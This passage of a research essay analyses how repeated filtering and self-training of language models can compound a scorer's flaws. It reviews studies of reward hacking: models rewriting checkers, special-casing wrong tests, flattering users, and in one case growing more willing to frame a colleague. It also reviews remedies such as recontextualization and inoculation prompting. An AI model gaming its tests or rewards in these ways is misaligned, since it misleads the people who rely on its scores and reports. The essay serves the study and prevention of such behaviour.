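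The effect of the number of updates is harder to isolate, because each update usually also moves the model further from its starting point. The models that Rafailov and colleagues trained got worse as they continued on fixed labels, so extra updates can do damage without fresh sampling. However, the models' KL divergence was rising at the same time. To separate the effect of more updates from that of greater distance, researchers would have to bring models to the same proxy score through a few large updates or many small ones, then compare their gold scores.

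None of these comparisons includes conditional training, the use that Dearnaley recommends. In 2022, Gao and colleagues suggested including it by conditioning a decision transformer on a range of proxy scores and measuring the gold score it achieves at each. If researchers used the same scorer, they could plot the results beside those for best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

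## Does repeated filtering become maximization?

Many training methods fall between selecting a model's best outputs once and training it with reinforcement learning. A developer can have a model write outputs, keep the ones that pass a filter, train the model on them, and repeat the process with the new model. Each round trains the model only to imitate filtered text, but the filter's ceiling of 1/q multiplies from round to round, so the model can eventually behave as it would have if trained on a reward.

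Developers often use this loop. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) names three well-known methods that use it: STaR, ReST and ReST-EM. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that look things up and write reports, lists two main ways to build training data automatically: copying a stronger model and repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output.

### Twenty doublings

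Suppose one text in a million has a flaw that makes the scorer always pass it, while other texts pass half the time, perhaps because the raters disagree. Filtering then doubles the odds that a text is flawed. If the retrained model reproduces the kept texts perfectly, the odds double again in the next round. Twenty doublings multiply the odds by about 1.05 million, so about half of the model's outputs are flawed after 20 rounds, and 99.9% are after 30.

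In general, if text x passes with probability a(x), the model's distribution after t rounds is proportional to

p(x) · a(x)^t.

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance, with the number of rounds in place of the guidance strength. As with guidance, the flaw spreads fastest when little ordinary text passes. It reaches even odds after about 1,375 rounds if 99% of ordinary text passes, but after six if 10% does.

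Suppose the scorer always gives the same text the same score, the threshold is fixed, and all acceptable text clears it. The first round removes the failing texts and makes every passing text more common by the same factor. Everything left passes the later rounds, so filtering a hundred times has the same effect as filtering once. Texts that pass because of the scorer's flaw therefore don't become more common relative to acceptable text.

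A threshold that moves with the model is much more dangerous. In the earlier example, where ordinary text scores 0.99 and the flawed text 1.0, a filter that keeps the better-scoring half of the outputs keeps the flawed text and, because the others tie, a random half of them. The odds of the flawed text therefore double each round, even though the scorer is perfectly consistent. When all scores differ, keeping the better half for 20 rounds amounts to keeping the top millionth of the original distribution. Best-of-n sampling compounds in the same way, so repeating it for t rounds is equivalent to taking the best of nᵗ samples once. Fifteen rounds of best-of-5 are equivalent to choosing the best of about 30 billion samples.

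A threshold such as "keep everything above 0.7" and a quota such as "keep the best 10%" can therefore select the same texts in the first round but produce very different models by the tenth. Real models learn each round's data imperfectly, so these figures describe the direction of change better than its speed.

### A reward that the model never sees

People can also act as the filter. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. If somebody trains a new generator on them, the users' taste has filtered its training data without anyone computing a score.

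Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads. In their account the current model draws K samples, and a person with a hidden reward r picks sample x with probability

exp(r(x)) / (sum of exp(r) over the K samples).

The next model learns to reproduce the picks. It has no access to the reward or to the rejected samples. Even so, the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

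(K − 1)/K · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r\*),

where Var is the variance under the current model and r\* is the highest reward within the original model's reach. The average keeps rising as long as the outputs differ in reward. In the limit it reaches exp(r\*) and the variance falls to zero.

The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the original model can produce outputs with rewards arbitrarily close to it. It also assumes that every new model fits its data exactly and that the hidden reward stays the same from round to round. If the original model has a positive probability of producing outputs with exactly the maximum reward, Ferbach and colleagues prove the stronger result that the models converge to the original distribution restricted to those outputs. A single strict filter that kept only those outputs would produce the same distribution that many gentler rounds approach.

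If K is very large, each round multiplies a text's probability by exp(r) and rescales, so t rounds multiply it by exp(t·r) and rescale. The result is the optimum of KL-penalized reward maximization with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1 and a thousand rounds to 0.001, so a developer who runs the loop for longer relaxes the penalty without choosing to. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on web-browsing agents, similarly notes that in training on filtered outputs, only the limit on the number of rounds penalizes divergence.

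The theorem concerns the hidden reward, which may differ from what anyone wants. Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds of retraining. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, whatever the object. This reward was not designed to favor any kind of object, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, and the proportions became increasingly uneven. A safety scorer that is slightly more confident about standard English than about African-American English could have the same effect on a model's dialect, though they did not test text.

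Mixing in real data changes the result. Suppose curated outputs make up a share s of each round's training data and the rest is the original data. If s is below 1/K, the KL divergence from the original data never exceeds

log[(1 − s)/(1 − sK)],

however many rounds follow. With four choices and 20% curated data, the limit is 1.4 nats, the same as for a filter that keeps a quarter of the texts. The average of exp(r) still ends up higher than in the original data. In the image experiment, a mix with one third curated images kept the ten kinds roughly even, while the reward rose and then leveled off.

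The same dilution works on the flaw that always passes when ordinary text passes half the time.

| Curated share of each round's data | Where the flawed text settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in a million |
| 20% | 1.3 in a million |
| 40% | 3 in a million |
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% |

Filtering doubles the flaw in the curated part of the data. If that part is less than half of the mix, the original data dilutes the flaw faster than the filter concentrates it. If it is more than half, the flaw grows until it makes up a large part of the output. A developer who adds some original data for stability may therefore get almost complete protection or very little, depending on whether the curated part stays below half.

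### Why one round stops short

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect filtering with reward within a single round. Let R(x) be 1 if text x passes the filter and 0 if it fails, let p be the distribution that produced the texts, and let π be the model in training. Reinforcement learning would maximize the model's pass rate, J(π). The developer only has samples from p, but can rewrite the pass rate as an average over them:

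J(π) = average over p of R(x) · π(x)/p(x).

This is valid as long as π writes nothing that p never would. The next step uses the fact that u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive number u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π(x)/p(x) gives

J(π) ≥ average over p of R(x) · (1 + log[π(x)/p(x)]).

Failing texts contribute nothing, and a fraction q of the texts pass, so

J(π) ≥ q · (1 + average over passing texts of log[π(x)/p(x)]).

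Training changes only π, and ordinary fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes the average of log π(x) over the passing texts. It therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su et al., 2025) gives the same proof line by line but drops the constants at the end, which leaves a lower bound that is never above zero. That bound is true but gives no information, because a pass rate can't be negative.

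Before training, π and p are the same, and the floor equals the real pass rate. As π and p diverge, the floor drops below the real pass rate. If training has fully matched the filtered distribution, the real pass rate is 100%, while the floor is 85% if half of the original texts passed, 33% if a tenth passed, and 6% if one in 100 did.

This gap protects against a scorer's mistakes because the logarithm gives diminishing returns. Making a passing text 1,000 times as common multiplies its contribution to the pass rate by 1,000, but its contribution to the floor by only 7.9. Supervised training therefore does best by spreading probability over all the passing texts in their filtered proportions rather than concentrating it on one.

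Qin and Springenberg illustrate the gap with a choice between two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right one always succeeds. The recorded data contains equal numbers of pulls on each. After filtering for success, the right lever is twice as common as the left, so a model trained on the successes pulls it two thirds of the time and succeeds in five sixths of its attempts. Reinforcement learning would train the model to pull it every time.

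They present this as a shortcoming, which it is if the successes are real. But the numbers are the same as in the doubling example. If the right lever always "succeeds" because the scorer misses a flaw, the imitator doubles the odds of that flaw and then stops, while a maximizer would go on to produce nothing else.

Sampling again removes the protection. At the start of a round, the floor and the pass rate have the same slope, so a very small update on freshly filtered outputs is, on average, the same as a policy-gradient update with a pass-or-fail reward. A developer who drew new samples after every such update would be doing reinforcement learning. Le Roux and colleagues note that training without negative examples tends to keep a model close to the distribution that generated its data, which limits how far it can progress before the developer has to sample again. Filtering therefore resembles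 training on a reward more closely when there is less training between samples.

Training can also lose the protection without drawing any new samples. Qin and Springenberg give each passing example a weight that grows as the model in training makes it more probable than it was in the original data. In the lever problem, this leads the model to pull the right lever every time, using the same fixed records. With 1,000 worked math solutions, their method got a 32-billion-parameter model to 66.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, against 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on those examples, a difference of only three problems out of 30. They also limited the weights, which can otherwise grow too large.

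*GFT* (2026) helps explain why such weights matter. It shows that ordinary fine-tuning on an example is equivalent to on-policy reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the example exactly, divided by the model's probability of writing it. An example that the model writes twice as often counts half as much each time, so being common brings no advantage. Dynamic fine-tuning cancels that division. Zhu, Su and colleagues proved that it gives a tighter floor than ordinary fine-tuning, but found that training then concentrates on fewer and fewer examples. On medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 31.4% before training, 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.2% after dynamic fine-tuning. Adding a KL penalty to the dynamic method raised the average to 42.0%. These models were copying reference answers, so the experiment is evidence about drift, not exploitation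 of a scorer.

### Expert iteration

Machine learning researchers call the loop expert iteration when each round trains the model on the best of several samples. In May 2024, *reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, described a team's experiment running expert iteration with flawed rewards. The team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had first fine-tuned to be helpful without regard to harm and to reason in a hidden scratchpad that the scorer couldn't read.

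The team wrote four sets of training tasks in which a model could score well by being dishonest. In one set, a person asks about an event they didn't witness, and the model earns a point for giving the answer the person already believes instead of the true one. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five replies to each of 100 prompts per set, and the team fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. In total, about 30,000 replies were scored.

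They then tested the model on four other sets of tasks that it had not trained on and that offered more serious ways to cheat. In one, it had to choose between a sound program that failed a mistaken test and a worthless one written only to pass the tests. In another, it played an email assistant that could hide a message accusing it of wrongdoing. On average, the model exploited the reward 2.6 times as often after training as before. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point for the email assistant to 19 for choosing programs. In its scratchpad, the trained model also reasoned more often about what the user believed and how somebody would evaluate its answer.

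This is strong evidence that filtering a model's own outputs can teach it to exploit a scorer, and that the habit can spread to new tasks. It is weaker evidence about the effect of repeating the filtering. Honest answers to these prompts received no reward, so no fixed threshold could have protected them. If a model cheats in 10% of its replies, the best of five will be a cheating reply 41% of the time. A model that copied those selections would have a cheating reply among its next five 93% of the time, so nearly all the replies selected in the second round would be cheating ones. A single strict filter would keep only cheating replies from the start. Developers' real data would contain far fewer prompts of this kind.

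The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on high-scoring replies that GPT-4 had written after being told to seek approval. The model exploited rewards on new tasks 1.3 to 2 times as often as the best comparison model, depending on whether it learned from fine-tuning or from examples in its prompt, and whether it had a scratchpad. So plain imitation of cheating also generalized. Comparing these figures with the earlier 2.6 doesn't show that the loop is worse, because the starting points and training data differed. The team left other algorithms, including the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, to future work.

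A filter can only keep what the model writes, so the way developers generate samples also matters. In an experiment reported in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), GPT-4o mini produced candidates by reflecting on earlier attempts and trying again. Training on the high-reward candidates may have made it more likely to learn to game its tasks than standard expert iteration did. A model that can revise its answer after a low score can reach an exploit it would almost never write on its first attempt. The filter then keeps the exploit, and the next model is trained on it.

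### When the developers close the loop

Dearnaley counts labelled pretraining as safe partly because the model has no influence over its own training data. But developers usually test a model, look at its failures, change the dataset or the threshold, train another version, and keep whichever scores better. One model's outputs then affect the next model's data, through the developers' decisions instead of an algorithm.

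If developers merely trained 50 versions at random and released the best-scoring one, an overrated kind of output could on average be at most 50 times as common in the released version as across all the versions. That is at most 3.9 nats of selection by the usual measure, compared with more than 100 in the reinforcement learning runs by Wang and colleagues.

However, developers don't usually make changes at random, so that ceiling usually doesn't apply. Suppose a test flags 40 insulting replies, and a developer removes the training pages that seem to have caused them. Insults the scorer can't detect aren't among those 40, so their sources stay in the training data. After several rounds, the score may be excellent, and most of the remaining insults will be ones the scorer misses. Those insults need not be more common than they were at the start, but the score will no longer be much use for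 finding the insults that remain.

There is little direct evidence on how far such loops go wrong. The closest evidence comes from coding agents that repeatedly edit a program and measure the result. An earlier version of the study, included with *SpecBench* (2026), found that 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics chips improved the proxy measure without improving performance on the real task. For a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. The share of these false improvements rose from 26.4% at 10 editing steps to 57.8% at 100. A team that retrains a language model would need years to complete 100 steps, and people may also be better than the agents at recognizing a false improvement.

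Speed is the clearest difference between the loops. A reinforcement learning run can go through hundreds of rounds of sampling and updating without anyone looking at the outputs. Expert iteration typically takes a handful of rounds, and each produces a dataset that people can read before training on it. In the doubling example, flawed text makes up about 0.1% of the data after ten rounds. Someone who then reads 3,000 of the kept texts has a 95% chance of finding a flawed one, ten rounds before such text makes up half the data. Developers can also log and read the outputs of a reinforcement learning run, but they have to arrange for the run to pause.

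A pause also gives them time to repair the scorer. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning loop in which a model that answered questions by searching learned to exploit the model that judged it. When the researchers kept training the judge on fresh outputs, the early exploitation fell substantially. In the third round, they added real data with verified answers, equal to 1% of a public training set, to raise the limit on further progress.

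Reading the data helps only if the reader can recognize the flaw. English-speaking developers might miss the Hindi insult that Perspective scored as harmless. In the loop that runs through the web, where users choose pictures and other people train new generators on them, there may be nobody responsible for checking the data.

Developers also weaken an independent check each time they act on it. If they train 20 versions and release the one with the best gold score, that score is no longer an unbiased estimate of how safe the chosen model is. Using the check only to reject versions below a fixed mark weakens it much less, as long as most acceptable versions pass and the developers don't keep adjusting a rejected one until it passes.

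## What can go wrong when the signal only selects or labels data?

Filtering a collection once and training on the result avoids these loops, but the model still copies whatever the filter missed. Suppose 5% of the texts are harmful, and the filter misses 10% of them and rejects 2% of the clean ones. Out of every 1,000 texts, it keeps 5 harmful ones and 931 clean ones, so about 0.53% of the remaining texts are harmful. A model that fits these texts perfectly will write harmful text at the same rate.

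### Errors in proportion

The rate stays near 0.53% however long training lasts, because learning to predict text pushes a model toward the frequencies in its data. The filter keeps 93.6% of the collection, so it can't make any text more than 1.07 times as common as before. If the filter misses half as many harmful texts, the model writes about half as much harmful text.

If the developer uses the same scorer for labels, the text labelled "good" is again 0.53% harmful. Of the 64 texts labelled "bad", 19 (30%) are clean, so the model may come to associate harmless subjects with the "bad" token. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a trade-off in setting the threshold for a token placed before hazardous sentences in biology texts. If the threshold is low, harmless sentences get the token too and the model's refusals spread to them, but if it is high, some hazardous sentences go unmarked.

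Real filters may have many more false alarms than this. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its target text and removed over 8% of the training data, but only 44% of what it removed was on target. At those rates, less than 0.1% of the remaining text is unwanted, but the filter has also removed harmless text making up about 4.5% of the original training data.

### When a small share matters

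An average of 0.53% can hide a much higher rate in one part of the data. Suppose Hindi makes up 5% of the collection, and the filter catches every harmful text in other languages but none in Hindi. About 10% of the Hindi text is harmful both before and after filtering. A test in English would find no problem with the model, even though people who write to it in Hindi would get no benefit from the filter.

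A small share of missed documents also matters when a filter is meant to keep a model from learning a subject, because a little text may be enough to teach it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from a web collection and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, or roughly one for every 200,000 tokens of its pretraining. Concentrated fine-tuning probably teaches faster than documents scattered through a collection, so this figure isn't an estimate of how much a filter can safely miss.

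Glarou and Jaggi got a more durable result by also using some of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made a batch of those documents less probable. The largest model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but it also lost somewhat more of its knowledge of biology.

### Honest solutions that taught cheating

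Even a scorer that makes no mistakes may not stop a model from learning something unwanted. Models trained by Li and colleagues worked out forbidden answers from text that contained none, and in a 2025 experiment a model learned to cheat from solutions that were all honest.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with some test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the wrong one. When told to pass the tests even if that meant writing such exceptions, the model cheated in 28% of its solutions. The researchers drew ten solutions to each problem and used another language model to select honest ones. They also checked the results by hand and removed two or three cheating solutions that the other model had missed, leaving 146 training examples.

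They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples after removing the instruction to pass the tests by any means. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before training. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same solutions made it cheat less.

The likely explanation is that the filter checked only the finished programs. Each example also included the model's written reasoning. In half of these passages the model mentioned the test cases, in about a third it said it intended to pass the tests, and in a fifth it pointed out that one test was wrong. The base distribution was what GPT-4o-mini writes when urged to cheat, and the filter removed the cheating but left much of the reasoning that tends to precede it. This fits Turner's account of reinforcement, in which training strengthens the steps that led to an output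 as well as the output itself.

Suppose a model's reasoning mentions passing the tests in 10% of its replies, and it cheats in 40% of those, or 4% of all replies. After training on honest solutions that often mention the tests, it mentions them in 50% of its replies and cheats in 20% of those, so its overall cheating rate rises to 10%. If another model started out mentioning the tests in 80% of its replies and cheating in 40% of those, or 32% of all replies, the same training would reduce its overall rate to 10%.

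The results for other OpenAI models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the instruction made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often from the start, cheat less. Every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in. The solutions may have carried a hidden statistical trace of the prompt, which a model can pick up from text written by a copy of itself. Such traces can't be the whole explanation, because the effect reached other models, but they may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

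Several readers pointed out that nobody had run the obvious control of training on the programs alone, which should remove most of the effect if the reasoning causes it. Another objection was to the claim that training on honest solutions produced nearly as much cheating as training on cheating ones. The model trained on cheating solutions had seen the instruction during training, so it may only have learned to obey instructions. Without the instruction, cheating solutions produced more cheating than honest ones, as one would expect.

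The experiment used one kind of task, with a multiple-choice variant, and a very small dataset. A model that fitted the examples perfectly would never cheat, so longer training might reverse the result. The researchers doubted that this mechanism explains why commercial models cheat today. The result is still a warning for developers who train on text from another model, since they may not know what prompt produced it and can't find out by filtering the final answers.

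### One check as a filter and then as a reward

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used the same flawed check to select training data and later to reward the model. The task is a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model gets one file with the puzzle and another with the program that checks the answer, and it can edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target to a number it can reach, or rewriting the checker to accept anything. The gold score is whether the answer solves the original puzzle. In this game it is exact and takes little compute, and the team kept it out of training.

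They collected about 16,000 attempts from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2% of the attempts that passed were cheats. They then trained open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the filtered attempts. These models almost never cheated afterwards, as proportional copying predicts.

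The team then trained these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the check. Within a few hundred steps, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B were cheating in 80% to 90% of their attempts, and in the final evaluation they cheated in over 96%. Neither had learned to cheat when trained by reinforcement learning without the filtered attempts. Only two of the eight models trained that way learned to cheat.

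This comparison comes close to the test that the pretraining studies lacked. Using the check as a filter left about one cheat in 80 examples, while using it as a reward made cheating the normal behavior of some models. But the reward usually had this effect only on models that had been trained on the cheats that the filter missed. Those models copied the cheats occasionally, which gave the reward something to reinforce. If each round of training doubles the odds of cheating, a model that starts by cheating once in 100 attempts will cheat half the time after about seven rounds, compared with 20 for a model that starts at once in a million.

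The copied examples also seem to have affected how the models cheated. After the supervised stage, Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by rewriting the checker, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target.

Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, even after training on the contaminated data, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time. To test whether smaller models needed more examples, the team built sets of 2,000 attempts in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating started sooner with higher shares, but Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time with any of the three sets. The 5% set contained only 100 cheats, fewer than the original data, so for this model the share of cheats seems to have mattered more than the number. The original set also contained far more honest attempts, which may have protected the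 model.

The tendency also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, the team used a language model to count how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for example by copying expected answers into the program. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after both stages of training. The language model's agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

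When every cheat was removed from the supervised data, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no cheating in Qwen2.5-7B. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy tested. Filtering can therefore protect a model even when the later reward is flawed. But this filter used the gold score, which exists because the puzzles have exact answers, and no safety filter has anything as reliable. The cheating in this study was also blatant and took a single step, so the results may not apply to subtler behavior.

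### What a later reward does to earlier safety

In Countdown-Code, the reward favored the behavior that the filter had missed. Most developers also reward a model for other things, such as solving math problems, and unsafe behavior sometimes helps with those. If a filter cuts the odds of such behavior tenfold, the odds need to double only about 3.3 times to return to where they were. If nothing limits the training, the filter only delays the unsafe behavior. If a KL penalty limits how much the odds can grow, they still end up ten times lower than they would have without the filter, because the penalty's formula multiplies the model's starting odds.

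Later reward training can also change what a control token means. If every reply in that training begins with the "good" token, the updates change what the model writes after it. The token then no longer stands for the text that the original scorer approved, and it may come to stand for whatever the later reward overrated.

Tice and colleagues had hoped that early examples of good behavior would give later training a better starting point, making a model less likely to pick up bad goals and protect them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested how long the effect lasts in a model similar to o4-mini. Korbak, who also ran the 2023 study, led the work. One copy of the model trained on 340 million tokens from Tice's dataset about well-behaved AIs, another trained on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went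 through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the copies still differed slightly in the expected order. In most of the chat tests, the two copies that had read different kinds of documents about AI behaved about equally well. When the models worked as agents, all three had similar average scores. Scores on every chat test except one about blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, so the later training did not simply make the models less safe. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) likewise reports that rewards for checkable answers can improve reasoning without making a model less safe.

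OpenAI tried only one kind of document, and only during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The documents took about three days to make, so better ones might have a more lasting effect.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a small amount of contrary data could reverse what a model had learned in midtraining. The models assigned ships to trade routes and had read 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning them. The team then fine-tuned one on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still knew the charter and claimed to prefer it, so asking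 the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

The type of later training also mattered, even without contrary examples. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning first. In the training cases, following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice, so the reward did not favor profit.

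By contrast, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that behavior wore off much less under harmless fine-tuning if a model had gone through midtraining first, although this was a single run without reinforcement learning. None of these experiments started with filtered or labelled pretraining text. They show that safety gained from added documents can be fragile, but the effect of a filter may last longer, because a model that has never seen something has to discover it before a reward can reinforce it.

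### Changing the prompt before the update

If a reward will reinforce some bad outputs anyway, a developer can try to control which situations the model associates them with. Recontextualization tries to do this by combining conditioning on a prompt with reward maximization. Each round has four steps.

1. The model writes replies to a prompt that discourages the bad behavior, for example by asking for honesty.
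2. The usual scorer, with all its flaws, rates the replies.
3. The software replaces the prompt with one that permits the bad behavior, for example by asking for lies.
4. The update makes the high-scoring replies more probable after the new prompt.

Users later give the model ordinary prompts that neither discourage nor encourage cheating. Suppose that before training the model cheats 5% of the time when told not to, 20% after a neutral prompt and 60% when told to cheat, and that the reward doubles the odds of cheating. Ordinary training on the neutral prompt raises cheating from 20% to 33%. With recontextualization, the model writes its replies after being told not to cheat, so even after the reward has favored the cheats, only about 10% of the reinforced replies are cheats. The model is then trained to give these replies when told to cheat. It used to cheat 60% of the time after that prompt,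 so it learns to cheat less. The experiment with GPT-4o-mini did the opposite, by taking replies to a prompt that encouraged cheating and pairing them with a neutral one.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (ICML 2026) reports that recontextualization kept models from learning four bad habits: writing for the grader at the expense of quality, adding special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the grading code, and flattering users. In the flattery experiment, which used three rounds of expert iteration, the reward gave extra credit for flattery. The recontextualized model flattered less than one trained normally, and its answers were just as good.

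The two prompts had to differ. In the experiment on writing for the grader, using the same prompt for both steps made the problem worse, whether that prompt encouraged the behavior, discouraged it or didn't mention it. General permission to aim for the grading criteria worked better than a description of the exact trick. This is encouraging because developers often suspect that a scorer has flaws without knowing what they are.

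An early experiment with a lie detector gave less clear results. The detector caught 70% of lies, and recontextualization reduced the deception that models learned from it. The researchers later noticed that swapping the prompts had made their algorithm ignore many of the replies, which restrained the model as a stronger penalty would. Random prompts worked about as well, so they changed the procedure for later experiments. When the detector caught 95% of lies, ordinary training did slightly better, reducing deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, compared with 6.0% for recontextualization.

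The method also trains a model on replies that disobey their prompts, which may weaken its ability to follow instructions. In the flattery experiment, recontextualized models scored about 2 percentage points lower than an ordinarily trained model on a test of following precise instructions. Nobody yet knows how well the method works over long training runs. If training gradually makes the model behave the same way after both prompts, the protection could disappear.

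### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting is a simpler, related method that uses the permissive prompt both when the model writes its replies and when it learns from them. Developers hope the model will cheat when it has permission and behave well otherwise. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has described using this technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

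Results under reinforcement learning have varied a lot. When Khalifa and colleagues told models about the loophole in the number game, the models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training but almost never after the hint was removed. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, had much less success with a 4-billion-parameter model and a coding task in which the model could define its own test. They tested each trained model with four prompts, one of which forbade cheating.

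| Training | Problems solved | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37–43% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 43–45% | 42–55% |
| With inoculation prompting | 38–40% | 23–45% |
| With a stronger KL penalty | 39–42% | 0% |
| With a KL penalty only under the default prompt | 43–45% | 0–0.2% |

The team's own method, in the last row, rewards the model under one prompt and penalizes it for changing its behavior under another, so it also combines a reward with conditioning. The usual KL penalty prevented cheating just as well, but mostly by preventing the model from learning anything. The differences in cheating are much too large to be noise, but the differences in problems solved are small compared with the variation between runs.

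Developers might prefer to mark the permissive situation with a special token, much as Korbak and colleagues marked bad text. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave when a certain token is present. They put this token in the prompt while fine-tuning the model on harmful advice, then removed it for testing. The model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without this preparation. However, ordinary inoculation prompts worked better, and prompts that resembled those used in training brought back some of the bad behavior. The results also didn't replicate reliably in a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

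*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes labeling outputs by how they were evaluated. The hope is that a model trained on weak evaluations will behave as if it faced stronger ones. This is like asking a decision transformer for a higher return than any in its data. So far the evidence comes from two small experiments.

Teaching a model in advance that it may exploit flawed tests, without changing the prompts used in reward training, has worked badly. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploiting flawed tests as a helpful way to find bugs. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. They then rewarded it for passing coding tests it could cheat on, and it became more broadly misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. For instance, it was more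 willing to frame a colleague. In models not trained on the documents, an inoculation prompt during reward training largely prevented the broader misalignment, although another team that tried to replicate the benefit of such prompts found none.
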